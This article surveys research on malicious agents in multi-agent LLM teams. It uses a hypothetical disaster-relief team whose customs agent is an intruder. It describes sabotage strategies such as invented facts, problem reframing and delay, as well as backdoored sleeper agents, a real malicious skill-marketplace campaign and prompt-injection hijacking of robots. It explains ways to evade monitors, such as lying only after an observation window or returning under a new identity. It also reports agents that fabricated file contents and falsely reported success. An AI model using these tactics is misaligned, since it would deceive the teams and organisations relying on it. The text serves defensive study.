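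For a third test, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 manipulated cards of varying subtlety from scratch. GPT-5.5 again did best, at 92.3%, and Mistral Nemo worst, at 25.8%. All nine judges had the same instructions, so an operator who switches to a cheaper model could lose most of the validator's protection without changing anything else.

These figures come from attackers who did not adapt. A real attacker could rewrite a card until it passed, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave such adversaries to future work. The judge also reads at most 6 kilobytes of a card, which was enough to read more than 95% of the cards from the web in full. An attacker could put a manipulation beyond that point, although the rules do flag unusually long descriptions. The 97.0% measures how often suspicious text was detected. No one tested whether the manipulated cards would have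 fooled an orchestrator, so it is unknown how many bad admissions this detection would prevent.

### A clean card and a harmful agent

The false customs agent could have a completely accurate card and still lie about which crossing is open. No check of the card could detect this, because an honest customs agent could publish an identical one. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest monitoring agents' behaviour after admission.

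Skill packages have the same weakness in a milder form. *AgentSpy* (2026), a paper on making agents' actions observable, tested packages with instructions for the agent to run an accompanying script. The harmful commands were in the script, so a reviewer who read only the description would not have found them. Agents carried out the harmful behaviour in 18 of 25 runs. A reviewer can open a package's script, unless the package downloads it later, but can't inspect the code of a remote A2A agent.

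A backdoored model is even harder to screen out. If the honest freight company built its customs agent on one, the backdoor might stay inactive until a shipment involved a particular manufacturer, and then steer the goods to the attacker's broker. Until then, the agent would do good work, so it would pass tests and earn good ratings from the other agents on its team. A scoring system like DyLAN would also rate it highly. A trial task could expose the backdoor only if it included the trigger.

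Research on this method of entry seems to have started with skill packages. Saha and colleagues mention recent attacks that embed a poisoned model in a package, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) cites one, BadSkill, by Tie, Shi and colleagues. Such attacks show that someone can ship a model inside a component that agents install, but not how often an orchestrator would prefer an agent built on such a model. That would depend largely on how good the model is at its ordinary work.

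### Malicious listings in a real marketplace

ClawHub, the source of Saha's test packages, has already been used in a large attack on real users. Koi Security began auditing the marketplace in late January 2026 and disclosed the attack, now known as ClawHavoc, on 1 February. The malicious packages stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that the attackers impersonated popular packages by using similar names, and manipulated the rankings by inflating download counts and ratings.

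To get listed, a publisher needed only one description file and an account more than a week old, and nobody verified who was behind the account. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious packages to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Before the campaign was discovered, nothing distinguished these accounts from those of honest newcomers.

Other counts differ because they were made on different dates and use different standards of proof. Koi's first audit found 341 malicious packages among 2,857, about 12%. A later scan by the security company Bitdefender found at least 824 among more than 10,700, according to *ASTELD* (2026). The 2026 *Technical Report: Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* gives only 76, but its researchers confirmed each by hand, did not have time to review everything their scanner had flagged, and counted republished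 copies separately.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious packages from ClawHub and found that 607 used an old trick, presenting a harmless task but first requiring the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite. Two others are more relevant to agent teams because they rewrote the description of the agent's identity and goals. An honest team member that loaded such a package could become compromised without any change to the team's list of agents.

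ClawHavoc is good evidence that attackers will fill an open marketplace with malicious entries once agents use it, though those entries were skill packages, not agents. None of the marketplace or A2A studies documents an attacker's agent joining a running team outside a laboratory. Attackers have had few opportunities because public A2A agents are still rare, and a successful insertion could go unrecorded because A2A keeps no list of a team's members.

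## How one added member changes the team's plan

Once the relief team has admitted the false customs agent, the attacker controls one of its five members. That member can change the plan only by sending messages that the others act on, because it can't edit the other specialists' software or overrule the orchestrator. Several research groups have measured how often this works, but they put the malicious agent in the team before the task began and kept the membership fixed, apart from one experiment in which a lying agent left partway through, so their results don't show whether a team would trust a latecomer more or less than a founding member.

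### Five ways to steer the shipment

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, studied malicious agents that hide their aim behind helpful-sounding contributions. In each team, they placed one agent with a secret strategy in a random position. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The teams answered 100 questions from each of six tests, covering general knowledge (MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro), school maths (GSM8K), arithmetic, biographies and programming (HumanEval). Xie and colleagues note that an attacker could add such an agent during a task, but in their experiments it took part from the start.

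One strategy, called reframing misalignment, is to redefine the team's problem. The relief team has to get vaccines to the flooded region quickly. The customs agent could keep bringing up paperwork until the team is looking for the route that needs the fewest permits instead of the fastest one. That goal would seem reasonable, and every message would be on topic for a customs specialist. In teams of equals that discussed each problem and then voted, this strategy cut the share of programming problems solved from 84% to 51%, because the honest members ended up writing code for a slightly altered problem.

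The agent could also leave the question alone and argue for a poor answer. It might favour a longer route through a second port because inspections there are more predictable. In Xie's version of this strategy, suboptimal fixation, the agent keeps promoting an option that is worse than the best one but hard to refute, usually by appealing to safety or simplicity. This lowered the accuracy of teams of equals on MMLU-Pro from 58% to 46%. A multiple-choice test is only a rough measure of the strategy's effect, since its other options are wrong rather than workable but worse. The longer route would still deliver the vaccines, but later and at a higher price, so the aid organisation might never learn that it had a better option.

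Presenting a made-up claim as common knowledge did the most damage overall. The customs agent could say that only one broker may clear refrigerated medicines, as if every freight company knew this. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a malicious agent recommends a software library that doesn't exist, and the team builds its program around it. In teams of equals, this strategy reduced programming scores from 84% to 55% and biography scores from 70% to 45%.

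*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) traces how a single lie spreads through a team. The researchers wrote 120 short stories in which an object moves from place to place, and showed each of five agents only part of the story. Together, the agents had enough information to work out where the object ended up. Two agents saw its last move, and in half of the runs one of them lied about it. The researchers tested separate teams built from GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5. At least three of the other four agents settled on the right location in 72.5% of runs when everyone was honest, compared with 14.2% when the witness lied. About half of the failed runs ended with a majority choosing the location the liar gave, and the rest ended without agreement.

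The second witness told the truth throughout, and the three members who had not seen the last move referred to both witnesses about equally often. Yet by the final round, 70.7% of those three members' statements endorsed the liar's location and only 25.4% endorsed the true one. The most disruptive lie was an invented extra move after the real last one. The customs agent could do the same by falsely reporting that a crossing closed an hour ago, which would override everything the team had read about it before. The relief team would also be more vulnerable than the teams in the experiment because it has no second customs specialist to contradict the first.

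A malicious agent can delay the team's plan without making it wrong. The customs agent could ask for one more permit check, then raise a side issue about packaging, while the vaccines sit in a refrigerated warehouse. Because the vaccines have a short shelf life, even a correct plan fails if it arrives too late. In Xie's tests, delaying tactics barely changed accuracy, but teams of equals used 56% more tokens, the small pieces of text that providers use to measure and bill a model's work.

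Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, tested whether an attacker can stop a group from agreeing at all. Three honest GPT-4o agents and one attacker started at random numbers between 0 and 20. All four could exchange messages and change their numbers, and the honest agents had ten rounds to reach the same number. They succeeded in 95% of runs when a fourth honest agent replaced the attacker, and in 86% when the attacker was a GPT-4o agent told to obstruct them. The researchers also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards behaviour that works, using a small model that predicted how honest agents would react. This attacker reduced agreement to 83%.

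With 500 runs for each kind of attacker, the drop from 95% is unlikely to be chance, but the three-point difference between the two attackers could easily be. The effect also depended on the honest agents' personalities, which the researchers set through instructions. The prompted attacker cut agreement from 96% to 72% among three "suggestible" agents. A group of two "stubborn" agents and one "neutral" agent agreed more often with either attacker than without one. Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary, and choosing a meeting point on a line is much simpler than making a shipping plan.

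Recursive delegation can let the attacker add a second agent to the team, in this case an inspection agent. Both specialists can then back the claim about the broker, and the orchestrator may take the second as confirmation of the first. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which two compromised agents coordinate through messages that look harmless, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

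*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of attacks on four-agent teams in fields such as healthcare and finance. It gave malicious instructions to existing members rather than adding new ones, and ran 50 cases of each attack with ten different models. Colluding agents achieved the attacker's aim in 0% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the type of team. A single Byzantine member, which gave false or nonsensical answers and misused its tools, succeeded much more often, in 20% to 70% of cases.

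Collusion is probably more dangerous than its low rate suggests. The agents almost never refused to take part, and in several cases the score was lower because one colluder completed its half of the job but the other failed. The attacker's two agents in the relief team would only have to repeat the same claim, which is easier than carrying out a two-part action.

### A simple model of drift

A small calculation shows how one stubborn member can move a group without ever winning an argument. Suppose the four honest members want to send 80% of the cargo through port A, and the intruder always says 20%. In every round, each honest member adopts the mean of all five views. If *x*(*t*) is the honest members' view after round *t*, in per cent, then

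*x*(*t* + 1) = (4*x*(*t*) + 20) / 5, with *x*(0) = 80.

Each round closes a fifth of the gap between the honest view and the intruder's, so

*x*(*t*) = 20 + 60 × 0.8^*t*.

The honest members move to 68% after one round, then to about 58%, 51%, 45% and 40% over the next four, and to about 26% after ten. No single round changes the plan dramatically, but because the intruder never compromises, the group moves closer to 20% with each round. Taking the median of the five views instead of the mean would hold the plan at 80%.

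The outcome also changes if honest members hold on to their own evidence. If each gives half the weight to its original 80% and half to the group's mean, the drift stops at 70%, however long the discussion lasts. Without that weight on the original estimate, a group with nine honest members would still be at about 55% after five rounds, so a larger team slows the drift in this model.

This simple opinion model does not describe agents built on language models, which may reject an argument, accept it in part or switch sides at once. In Yan's experiment, about 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived teams in how often the majority was correct appeared as soon as the members read one another's testimony, before any discussion. Three rounds of discussion then widened the gap by about nine percentage points. If planning teams behave in the same way, the customs agent's first report will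 matter more than its persistence.

The averaging model predicts that an intruder's influence can persist after it is removed. If the orchestrator removes the intruder after five rounds, all four honest members already want 40%, so their mean is 40% and they stay there. Yan and colleagues tested this prediction by running the 120 stories again with GPT-5.5 and removing one witness after the testimony, before the discussion. When that witness had left only a blank statement, the other four reached a correct majority in 93 cases, or 77.5%. When it had left a lie, they did so in about 31%. The team could usually reach the right answer without the witness's information, but the lie still misled it after the witness was gone. Across the 120 stories, 273 honest members still referred to the lie in the last round of discussion, and 197 of them endorsed the location it gave.

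Here the membership did change during the run, but because an agent left. For the relief team, this suggests that dismissing the customs agent would not restore the original route, because by then the transport and budget agents would be repeating the false claim as their own.

### Team structure and the intruder's position

Xie and colleagues tested each strategy in three kinds of team. In the first, a coordinator split up the task and a checker reviewed the answers at the end. The second was the team of equals. In the third, which they call layered, an analyst passed parts of the problem down to specialists, and a final agent combined and checked their work. The table shows the average loss of accuracy across the six tests, in percentage points.

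| Strategy | Equals | Coordinator | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redefining the problem | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Favouring a poor option | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Inventing a fact | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Delaying | 1.3 | none | 1.2 |
| Extra tokens used under delay | 56% | 25% | 49% |

Invented facts did twice as much damage in teams of equals as in teams with a coordinator. A likely reason is that equals all see a false claim at once, whereas a coordinator gives each member only part of the discussion. Poor options did the same damage however the team was organized. Individual scores vary by two to five points by chance, so only the larger differences mean much.

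A coordinator's advantage is also smaller than it looks. Without an attacker, teams with a coordinator scored lowest, averaging 70.7% against 75.8% for the other two kinds, so their scores had less room to fall. When the malicious agent redefined the problem, all three kinds scored about 64%. The same strategy cut layered teams' score on school maths from 94% to 69%, although Xie and colleagues describe these teams as robust.

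*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports larger differences. Faulty members lowered accuracy by 5.5 points in hierarchical teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 23.7 in linear teams, which pass work down a chain. The paper attributes the hierarchy's resilience to an agent at the top that sees several members' answers to the same question and can discard one that differs from the rest. The relief team's orchestrator would lack this protection for customs advice, because it gets only one answer about the crossing.

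Huang and colleagues made members faulty either by rewriting their roles or by inserting errors into their messages. With GPT-3.5, the inserted errors did slightly more damage (12.1 points against 11.4). Agents with rewritten roles tended to lose track of their sabotage and accept their teammates' corrections. An attacker who instructs an ordinary model to mislead a team may have the same problem, because the model's tendency to cooperate works against the instruction.

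Kavathekar and colleagues found that a team's structure had little effect on how often a single Byzantine member succeeded. Averaged over the ten models, it succeeded in about 44% of cases under a central orchestrator and 47% in teams without one. Structure mattered more when two members with similar jobs deliberately contradicted each other, which worked in about 10% of cases with an orchestrator and 23% when agents took fixed turns.

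In a comparison relevant to dynamic teams, they report higher safety scores for CrewAI, a framework that assigns tasks before the run, than for AutoGen, which assigns them during it. They suggest that early assignment is the reason, but one model accounts for much of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B scored 77 and 91 out of 100 in CrewAI's two types of team, largely because it refused so many requests. Without it, teams with an orchestrator averaged about 30.5 in CrewAI and 30.9 in AutoGen, across the six models that ran in both. CrewAI still led by about five points in teams that worked in sequence. The scores also include attacks that planted text, so they are weak evidence about malicious members in particular.

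In all these comparisons, the intruder's position may matter as much as the team's layout. Xie and colleagues expect a team to become highly vulnerable if the attacker is the coordinator, though their published averages combine results from all positions. Even without coordinating anything, the customs agent would be the only source for a fact the whole route depends on, much like the lying witness in Yan's stories.

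### Robots that worked around a hijacked teammate

Honest members can sometimes make up for a bad one. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested teams of two or three robots, controlled by GPT-4o-mini, that had to put food in a fridge in a simulated kitchen. The researchers hijacked one robot by planting text among the things it observed, to try to make it break a mug and an egg. The teams were fixed, so the attack took over an existing member rather than adding a new one.

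When the last of three robots was hijacked, the other two did more of the work. The first robot's useful actions rose from an average of 19.8 to 25.2 per run, and the second's from 13.4 to 16.2. The team finished its task in four runs out of five, compared with two out of five without the hijacking. With so few runs, this is very weak evidence that the hijacking helped. If it made no difference, chance would still put the hijacked team at least this far ahead about one time in four.

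With only two robots, the first increased its useful actions by 35% when the second was hijacked, but the pair never finished the task in five attempts. With three robots, the researchers counted the attack as successful in all five runs, even though the team did better than usual at getting the food into the fridge. Someone who checked only the fridge would have missed the broken crockery.

The order of the robots also mattered. In teams of two, text planted in the first robot's observations led the second to carry out some of the sabotage in every run, but text planted in the second robot's observations never affected the first. The system chose every robot's actions with a single request to the language model, and the first robot's observations came earlier in that request. When Nagaraja and colleagues gave each robot a separate request, the share of runs in which the sabotage spread to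 the second robot dropped from 60% to zero.

This shared control makes it hard to apply the findings to the relief team. One model was allocating work to all the robots, so the two honest ones did not independently notice that another was struggling. Agents run by different organisations would have to notice the problem themselves. Extra effort also helps only with work that other agents can do. The transport and warehouse agents can't make up for false customs advice by working harder, because they have no way of knowing that it is false.

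### Team size and model strength

When Xie and colleagues increased teams of equals from three agents to six on the programming test, with one agent redefining the problem, the share of problems solved fell from 56% to 31%. It also fell as they raised the number of discussion rounds from one to four. In the averaging model, by contrast, adding honest members dilutes a single intruder's influence. Honest members who accept the altered problem repeat it to the others, so extra members and extra rounds may spread it further. Larger teams may also coordinate worse even when everyone is honest. The experiment varied team size only for teams under attack, so it can't separate the two explanations.

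Extra members had a different effect in Yan's stories, where they left the group undecided. The researchers added three observers who had seen none of the events and let them comment after each round of discussion. Majorities for the location the liar gave fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer, because the observers referred to both witnesses' testimony and seldom endorsed either. For the relief team, indecision could be safer if a person then steps in to check the crossing, but it could also cause the delay the attacker wants, which would spoil the vaccines.

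The evidence on whether stronger models resist better is mixed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?*, paired an agent built on the Qwen2 model with partners built on other models to decide whether a request was harmful. An attacker who knew only the Qwen2 agent added text to the request to make that agent call it safe and argue for that verdict. The attack counted as a success if both agents then agreed that the request was safe. It compromised an existing member of the team and did not add a new one.

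To find text that would keep the Qwen2 agent on the attacker's side throughout a debate, Liu and colleagues had the agent argue with a stubborn copy of itself and adjusted the text, giving the most weight to the earliest exchanges. In tests on nearly 50 harmful requests, the text brought a Llama 3 partner to the attacker's side 97% of the time and a Llama 2 partner 58% of the time, compared with 73% and 26% for an existing method that ignored the debate. The rate was only 8% for Vicuna, an older model than Llama 3. Pairs that included Vicuna reached a wrong conclusion of any kind in only about 22% of cases, so failure to agree does not fully explain the low rate.

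These pairs allow an unusually clean comparison because only the manipulated agent's partner changes. In most of the other experiments, every agent in a team runs on the same model, so a stronger model improves the attacker along with its targets, which may be why the results look so uneven. Under an orchestrator, the Byzantine member in TAMAS succeeded in 38% of cases with GPT-4o and in 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Among the three much newer models Yan tested, Grok-4.5 did best when everyone was honest and worst when one witness lied, with its rate of correct majorities falling by 79 points. An organisation therefore can't assume that its most capable model will be the hardest to mislead.

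### Questioning the suspect

Xie and colleagues also built a detector, AgentXposed, that looks for hidden sabotage by tracking changes in an agent's apparent personality. It uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits, one of which combines honesty and humility and has been linked to deceptive behaviour in people. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on every trait based on its early messages, then updates the scores as the task continues. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, AgentXposed starts asking it follow-up questions adapted from the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. The detector needs no access to an agent's hidden instructions, so an organisation could in principle use it on agents that others run.

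On records of teams answering MMLU questions, AgentXposed did best among subtler attacks at detecting agents that favoured poor options in layered teams. It caught 77.5% of them, and 83.8% of its accusations were correct. It did worst against agents that caused delays in teams of equals, catching 56% of them, with about three quarters of its accusations correct. It caught up to 95% of agents that used cruder attacks, such as confidently stating obvious falsehoods, in teams with a coordinator. An agent that joins with bad intentions poses a further problem. Its first messages are already deceptive, so the detector would measure later changes against a false starting point.

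Xie and colleagues tested two responses to agents caught favouring poor options, with mixed results. Removing the agent raised accuracy by around ten points on several knowledge and arithmetic tests, but it lowered programming scores for every kind of team, perhaps because the team had one fewer member to do the work. Reminding the agent of its proper role, as a client might, raised programming scores by two to four points. A reminder can work on a model with bad instructions, but an attacker who runs the customs agent could have it acknowledge the client's reminder and continue as before.

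## Why changing membership makes an intruder hard to detect

Most methods of finding a malicious member, including AgentXposed, compare an agent's behavior with its own past or with the way its team normally works. A change of membership weakens both comparisons.

### A newcomer has no history

After a year with the same transport agent, the relief organisation knows roughly how often that agent is wrong, but it has no such record for the customs agent. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) describes a system that picks a team for each question from a larger pool of agents and divides a reward among the members according to their contributions. Over time, the system learns a credibility score for each agent. The score helps only with agents that return, so the developer has to choose a starting score for a first-time member. A high starting score gives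 an attacker influence immediately, but a low one makes the team ignore the specialist it recruited.

The orchestrator could instead judge the customs agent by its work on the shipment. Suppose honest members make errors in 10% of their contributions and an intruder in 30%. The orchestrator could use a test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, which keeps a running score of the evidence and stops as soon as the score is decisive. An intruder is three times as likely as an honest member to make an error, so each error adds ln(0.3/0.1) ≈ 1.099 to the score. Each sound contribution subtracts ln(0.9/0.7) ≈ 0.251. If the organisation accepts a 5% chance of flagging an honest member as an intruder and a 5% chance of clearing an intruder, the orchestrator flags the agent when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 and clears it at −2.94.

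An intruder's score rises on average by 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251 ≈ 0.154 per contribution. The test ends at the upper limit in 95% of cases and at the lower one in 5%, so the average final score is 0.9 × 2.94 ≈ 2.65. Dividing one by the other gives

2.65 / 0.154 ≈ 17 contributions.

The true average is slightly higher because the last contribution usually pushes the score a little past the limit. Clearing an honest member takes longer, about 23 contributions.

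A short-lived team may never supply that many contributions. In Yan's experiment with the lying witness, the agents gave their testimony and then discussed it for only three rounds. Wald's test would identify the intruder about 8% of the time after five contributions and about 28% after ten. No other test with the same error rates needs fewer contributions on average, so switching tests would not help much. An attacker can also delay detection by lying less often. If the intruder errs in 20% of its contributions and the organisation sets the test for that rate, the average number of contributions needed rises to about 60.

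The calculation makes the orchestrator's position look better than it is. It assumes that the organisation knows both error rates, that they stay constant and that someone can check every contribution immediately, but the relief team has no second customs expert to do this. It also assumes that errors are independent. An honest agent that has misread one import rule will repeat the mistake in every answer that depends on it, and three errors in its first four contributions are enough for it to be classed as an intruder. An attacker may need to make only one false statement, about which crossing is open.

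### Outlasting the observation

The test cannot detect a sleeper agent until its trigger appears, because the agent has not yet done anything the test counts. Musaffar, Singh and Bullo (2026), in *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs*, studied recordings of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI assistant, that played 25 rounds of a trivia game. The assistant won the players' trust by helping them for the first ten rounds, then worked against them for the last fifteen. The researchers asked language models to judge from the players' chat, choices and trust ratings whether the assistant was hostile. The models did not see the trivia questions or the answers.

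Given ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 classified 82.0% of samples correctly and GPT-4.1 81.2%, while GPT-4o did no better than chance. With five rounds, o3 scored 82.4% and GPT-4.1 79.4%. Given a single round, all the models without extra training labelled every assistant helpful. Musaffar and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, on 50 single rounds. It caught every hostile round but also flagged 17.8% of the helpful ones, so an honest assistant would set off nearly two false alarms in ten rounds on average. Waiting for three flagged rounds before labelling the assistant hostile gave the best overall accuracy, about 78%.

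These results come from fixed teams. They measure detection after the hostility has begun, because the researchers drew each longer sample from either the helpful or the hostile stretch. An observer that stopped watching after ten rounds would have seen no hostile behaviour. Similarly, the false customs agent could give accurate advice on tents and water filters and lie only when the vaccines come up. Musaffar and colleagues also warn that they did not test an adversary that tries to look cooperative to a language model.

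An agent that the team catches may come back under a new name, and its running score then starts again from zero. Yang and colleagues observe that members of some systems have only temporary identities, in which case the operator has to decide how much trust a new identity inherits. In the earlier example, Wald's test would identify 28% of intruders that make ten contributions under one name, but only 16% of those that make five, leave, and return under another name to make five more. How hard it is to get a new identity therefore affects detection as well as admission.

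### Normal behaviour changes with the team

A monitor could watch the whole team rather than individual records, and raise an alarm when the team's messages or plans depart from the usual pattern. If the team's members and job stay the same, the monitor can at least learn that pattern. But when the relief team admits a customs agent, the transport agent starts sending it questions, the route changes and the budget agent revises its figures. All of this would happen whether the customs agent was a genuine specialist or an impostor.

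If the developer lets the monitor relearn what is normal after each admission, the new baseline will include the intruder's behaviour, but if the monitor keeps the old baseline, it will raise an alarm about every honest newcomer. Ko and colleagues note that existing defences have trouble with attackers that adapt as the group changes.

Guarantees that depend on counting members have a similar weakness. Classical methods for reaching agreement despite Byzantine members, which may behave in any way, work only if fewer than a third of the members are malicious. The relief team meets this condition with one intruder among its five members. If the customs agent brings in its own inspection agent and the orchestrator counts it as a member, two of the six members, exactly a third, are malicious. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the attacker hasn't taken over any honest agents. As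 Yang and colleagues point out, a claim that a system tolerates a certain fraction of malicious members is incomplete unless the system also defines who counts as a member.

### Honest faults that resemble sabotage

After a monitor notices odd behaviour, somebody still has to work out the cause, because agents sometimes deceive even when no attacker is involved. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 widely used agents on tasks with obstacles, such as a file that the agent could not download. There was no attacker and the users asked for nothing dishonest, but all 11 agents showed deceptive behaviour, such as inventing the file's contents, saving them and reporting success. A legitimate customs agent that can't reach a permit database might likewise invent a permit number. The relief team should reject that permit, but it would be wrong to conclude that an attacker had joined.

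Expertise can also look suspicious because a good specialist will often disagree with the team. The team sought a customs agent because it needed knowledge its members didn't have. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) placed a saboteur in fixed teams that had to rank equipment for survival on the Moon or at sea. The saboteur received the worst possible ranking and argued for it, but the teams' results barely suffered. The paper suggests that discussion diluted the saboteur's view because it was so far from everyone else's, and that the same dilution stops teams from making use of a real expert. If so, a team that resists outsiders by discounting unusual opinions will also discount the customs specialist it needs.

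False alarms become a serious problem when most newcomers are honest. Suppose 1% of newcomers are malicious, and a detector flags 90% of the malicious ones and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 newcomers, it flags 90 of the 100 malicious agents and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, about 15%, are correct. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument about computer networks and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

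A detector this accurate is realistic, since GPT-5.5 came very close to both rates on the agent cards from the web described earlier. The 1% is an assumption, because nobody has measured what share of the agents that join running teams are malicious. When Koi Security first audited the ClawHub marketplace, about 12% of its packages were malicious. If the same share of joining agents were malicious, 71% of the detector's alarms would be correct. At 1%, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of its alarms to be correct.

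The calculation also assumes that the detector judges each newcomer once. If it judged every message separately and independently flagged 5% of honest agents' messages by mistake, 58% of honest agents would set off at least one false alarm within 17 messages. Collecting more evidence about an agent, as Wald's test requires, therefore helps only if the monitor combines it into a single judgement.

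### Adapting to strangers and suspecting them

Research on ad hoc teamwork studies how an agent can work with unknown partners without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), which extends the field's approach to language models, traces the field to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005 and a formal definition by Stone and colleagues in 2010. According to *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), one of the agent's main tasks is to model its partners, for example by classifying them into types based on their behaviour, so that it can adapt to them.

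This works well if the partners want the task to succeed. When the customs agent keeps steering the cargo towards a longer route, a cooperative transport agent infers that the customs agent has a reason and plans around it. An attacker depends on that adjustment. A transport agent that refused to adjust without proof would be harder to manipulate, but it would also benefit little from a genuine customs specialist.

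In *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) reported that, with one exception, researchers in the field had assumed full cooperation and so left out adversaries. They argue that an agent may need to treat an adversary differently from a partner with low skill. In the relief team, for instance, the transport agent could help an incompetent customs agent by asking it clearer questions and sending more details about the cargo, but doing the same with an attacker would give it useful information. Fujimoto and colleagues want researchers to model a group's "openness", meaning how new agents enter it, including how often adversaries arrive and how varied they are. Their short position paper reports no experiments.

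Later work has only partly relaxed the assumption that agents cooperate. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) covers teams whose size changes, but its agents still share a goal, even if they don't all work well together. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, train an agent against the least favourable mix of partners, which improves its worst-case performance. This prepares the agent for partners that are hard to work with, but such partners can still share its goal.

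The closest treatment of the conflict comes from research on training several agents together with rewards. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that treating every partner as a possible adversary, as some earlier methods do, can make agents too cautious to cooperate well. Their agents start with a belief about which partners are hostile and update it by Bayes' rule after each observation, then cooperate with probable allies and guard against probable enemies. In two games and a simple matrix test, these agents resisted attacks better than those trained by earlier methods.

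However, the mathematical guarantee applies only as time goes to infinity, when the beliefs have settled on the truth. Five pieces of customs advice from an agent are far too few for that. The model also allows only one attacker and fixes who is hostile at the start of each episode, so it does not cover a hostile agent that joins halfway through or an honest one that an attacker takes over during the task.

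In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) measured how much suspicion harms a team. Four agents running on GPT-5.4 mini made soup in a version of the video game Overcooked, talking to each other as they worked. In most runs, one of them was a saboteur that misbehaved about 30% of the time. One kind promised one action and took another, a second took over other agents' jobs, and a third left half-prepared ingredients in inconvenient places. The researchers told the other agents either to point out bottlenecks only or to also identify who was causing them.

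The stronger instruction raised the average from 2.7 soups to 4.8 in teams with the saboteur that misplaced ingredients, but lowered it from 8.0 to 5.0 in teams with no saboteur. The agents in those teams mistook ordinary delays for a teammate's failure, and every accusation interrupted both the accuser and the accused. Taken at face value, these averages mean that the stronger instruction would raise the overall average only if more than 59% of teams contained this kind of saboteur. Under the stronger instruction, teams with no saboteur even made fewer soups than teams with either of the other two kinds of saboteur, which averaged 6.5.

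Agents found it harder to recognise what was wrong than to name a suspect. When the saboteur misplaced ingredients, agents blamed it in 97% of episodes, but in only 31% did any message both name it and describe the breakdown. The stronger instruction also led agents to blame honest teammates, so an accusation alone is weak evidence. The saboteur was always one of the original four agents, and Heo and colleagues did not test misbehaviour that started partway through an episode.

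### Logs that end at an organisation's boundary

If the vaccines end up at the wrong crossing, the relief organisation can look up the message that sent them there. But another organisation holds the log of what the customs agent read before writing that message, and if the agent used a subcontractor, a third organisation holds part of the record. Ko and colleagues call this problem cross-domain provenance obscurity, where provenance means the record of which agent or source a message, fact or decision came from.

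Ko and colleagues describe a hypothetical but plausible attack in which a compromised financial agent slightly alters a revenue forecast. A trading agent at another company then relies on the forecast for a large trade. Because the two companies keep separate logs, auditors cannot trace the bad trade to the altered forecast. Contracts or regulations may also forbid the companies from sharing their logs.

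Separate logs are also one reason a newcomer has no history. Another client might already have caught the same customs agent lying, but unless that client tells others, the relief organisation will treat the agent as new.

Information about sources also gets lost inside the agents. A language model combines everything it reads without labelling where each part of its output came from, so the budget agent can report a clearance fee without showing that the figure came from the customs agent. Developers can ask the model to cite its sources or try to estimate which inputs influenced an answer. But Ko and colleagues expect such explanations to be incomplete when several models are chained together, and an attacker may be able to manipulate the explanations.

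Researchers often lack this information even in their own experiments. Of the 44 evaluation works that Yang and colleagues audited, 20 examined a full record of what the agents did, but only one of them, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which others. Yang and colleagues add that such a graph can't prove what caused a failure and recommend replaying the run or removing a suspected step to see whether the outcome changes. The relief organisation could rerun its own agents without the customs advice, but it can't rerun the customs agent, because someone else operates it.

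### What the security evaluations leave untested

The same audit found little direct evidence about changing teams. Of the 44 works, 42 kept membership fixed, including the study that tested AgentXposed, the TAMAS benchmark and A2ASecBench, all described earlier. The two exceptions, Agent-BOM and *When Child Inherits*, allowed limited spawning, in which a system starts new agents during a run. In both, one administrator controlled the whole system, so neither tested admitting a stranger's agent.

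Yang and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks begin after the agents' relationships are in place, so they provide little evidence about how agents enter, how trust changes during a run, or how an operator removes access. The papers also don't show whether a detector that works on four agents still works when a fifth joins, or whether it would recognise an expelled agent that returned under another name.

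The gap does not prove that dynamic teams are less safe. Several reasons to expect poor detection are inferred from how detectors work, and the supporting measurements come from fixed teams. Yang and colleagues call for tests with agents managed by different organisations, in which researchers follow members from discovery and admission to removal.

### Joining is a visible event

Changing membership also gives defenders one advantage, because the orchestrator knows when an agent joins and which agent is new. The team gets no such notice when an attacker takes over the transport agent or plants text on the port authority's web page. The orchestrator can save the plan just before the customs agent joins and compare later versions with it. This comparison needs no history of the agent, and it can show that the vaccines changed route soon after the agent joined. An honest specialist may cause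 the same change, so the comparison can't establish who is malicious, but it can show which claim to check.

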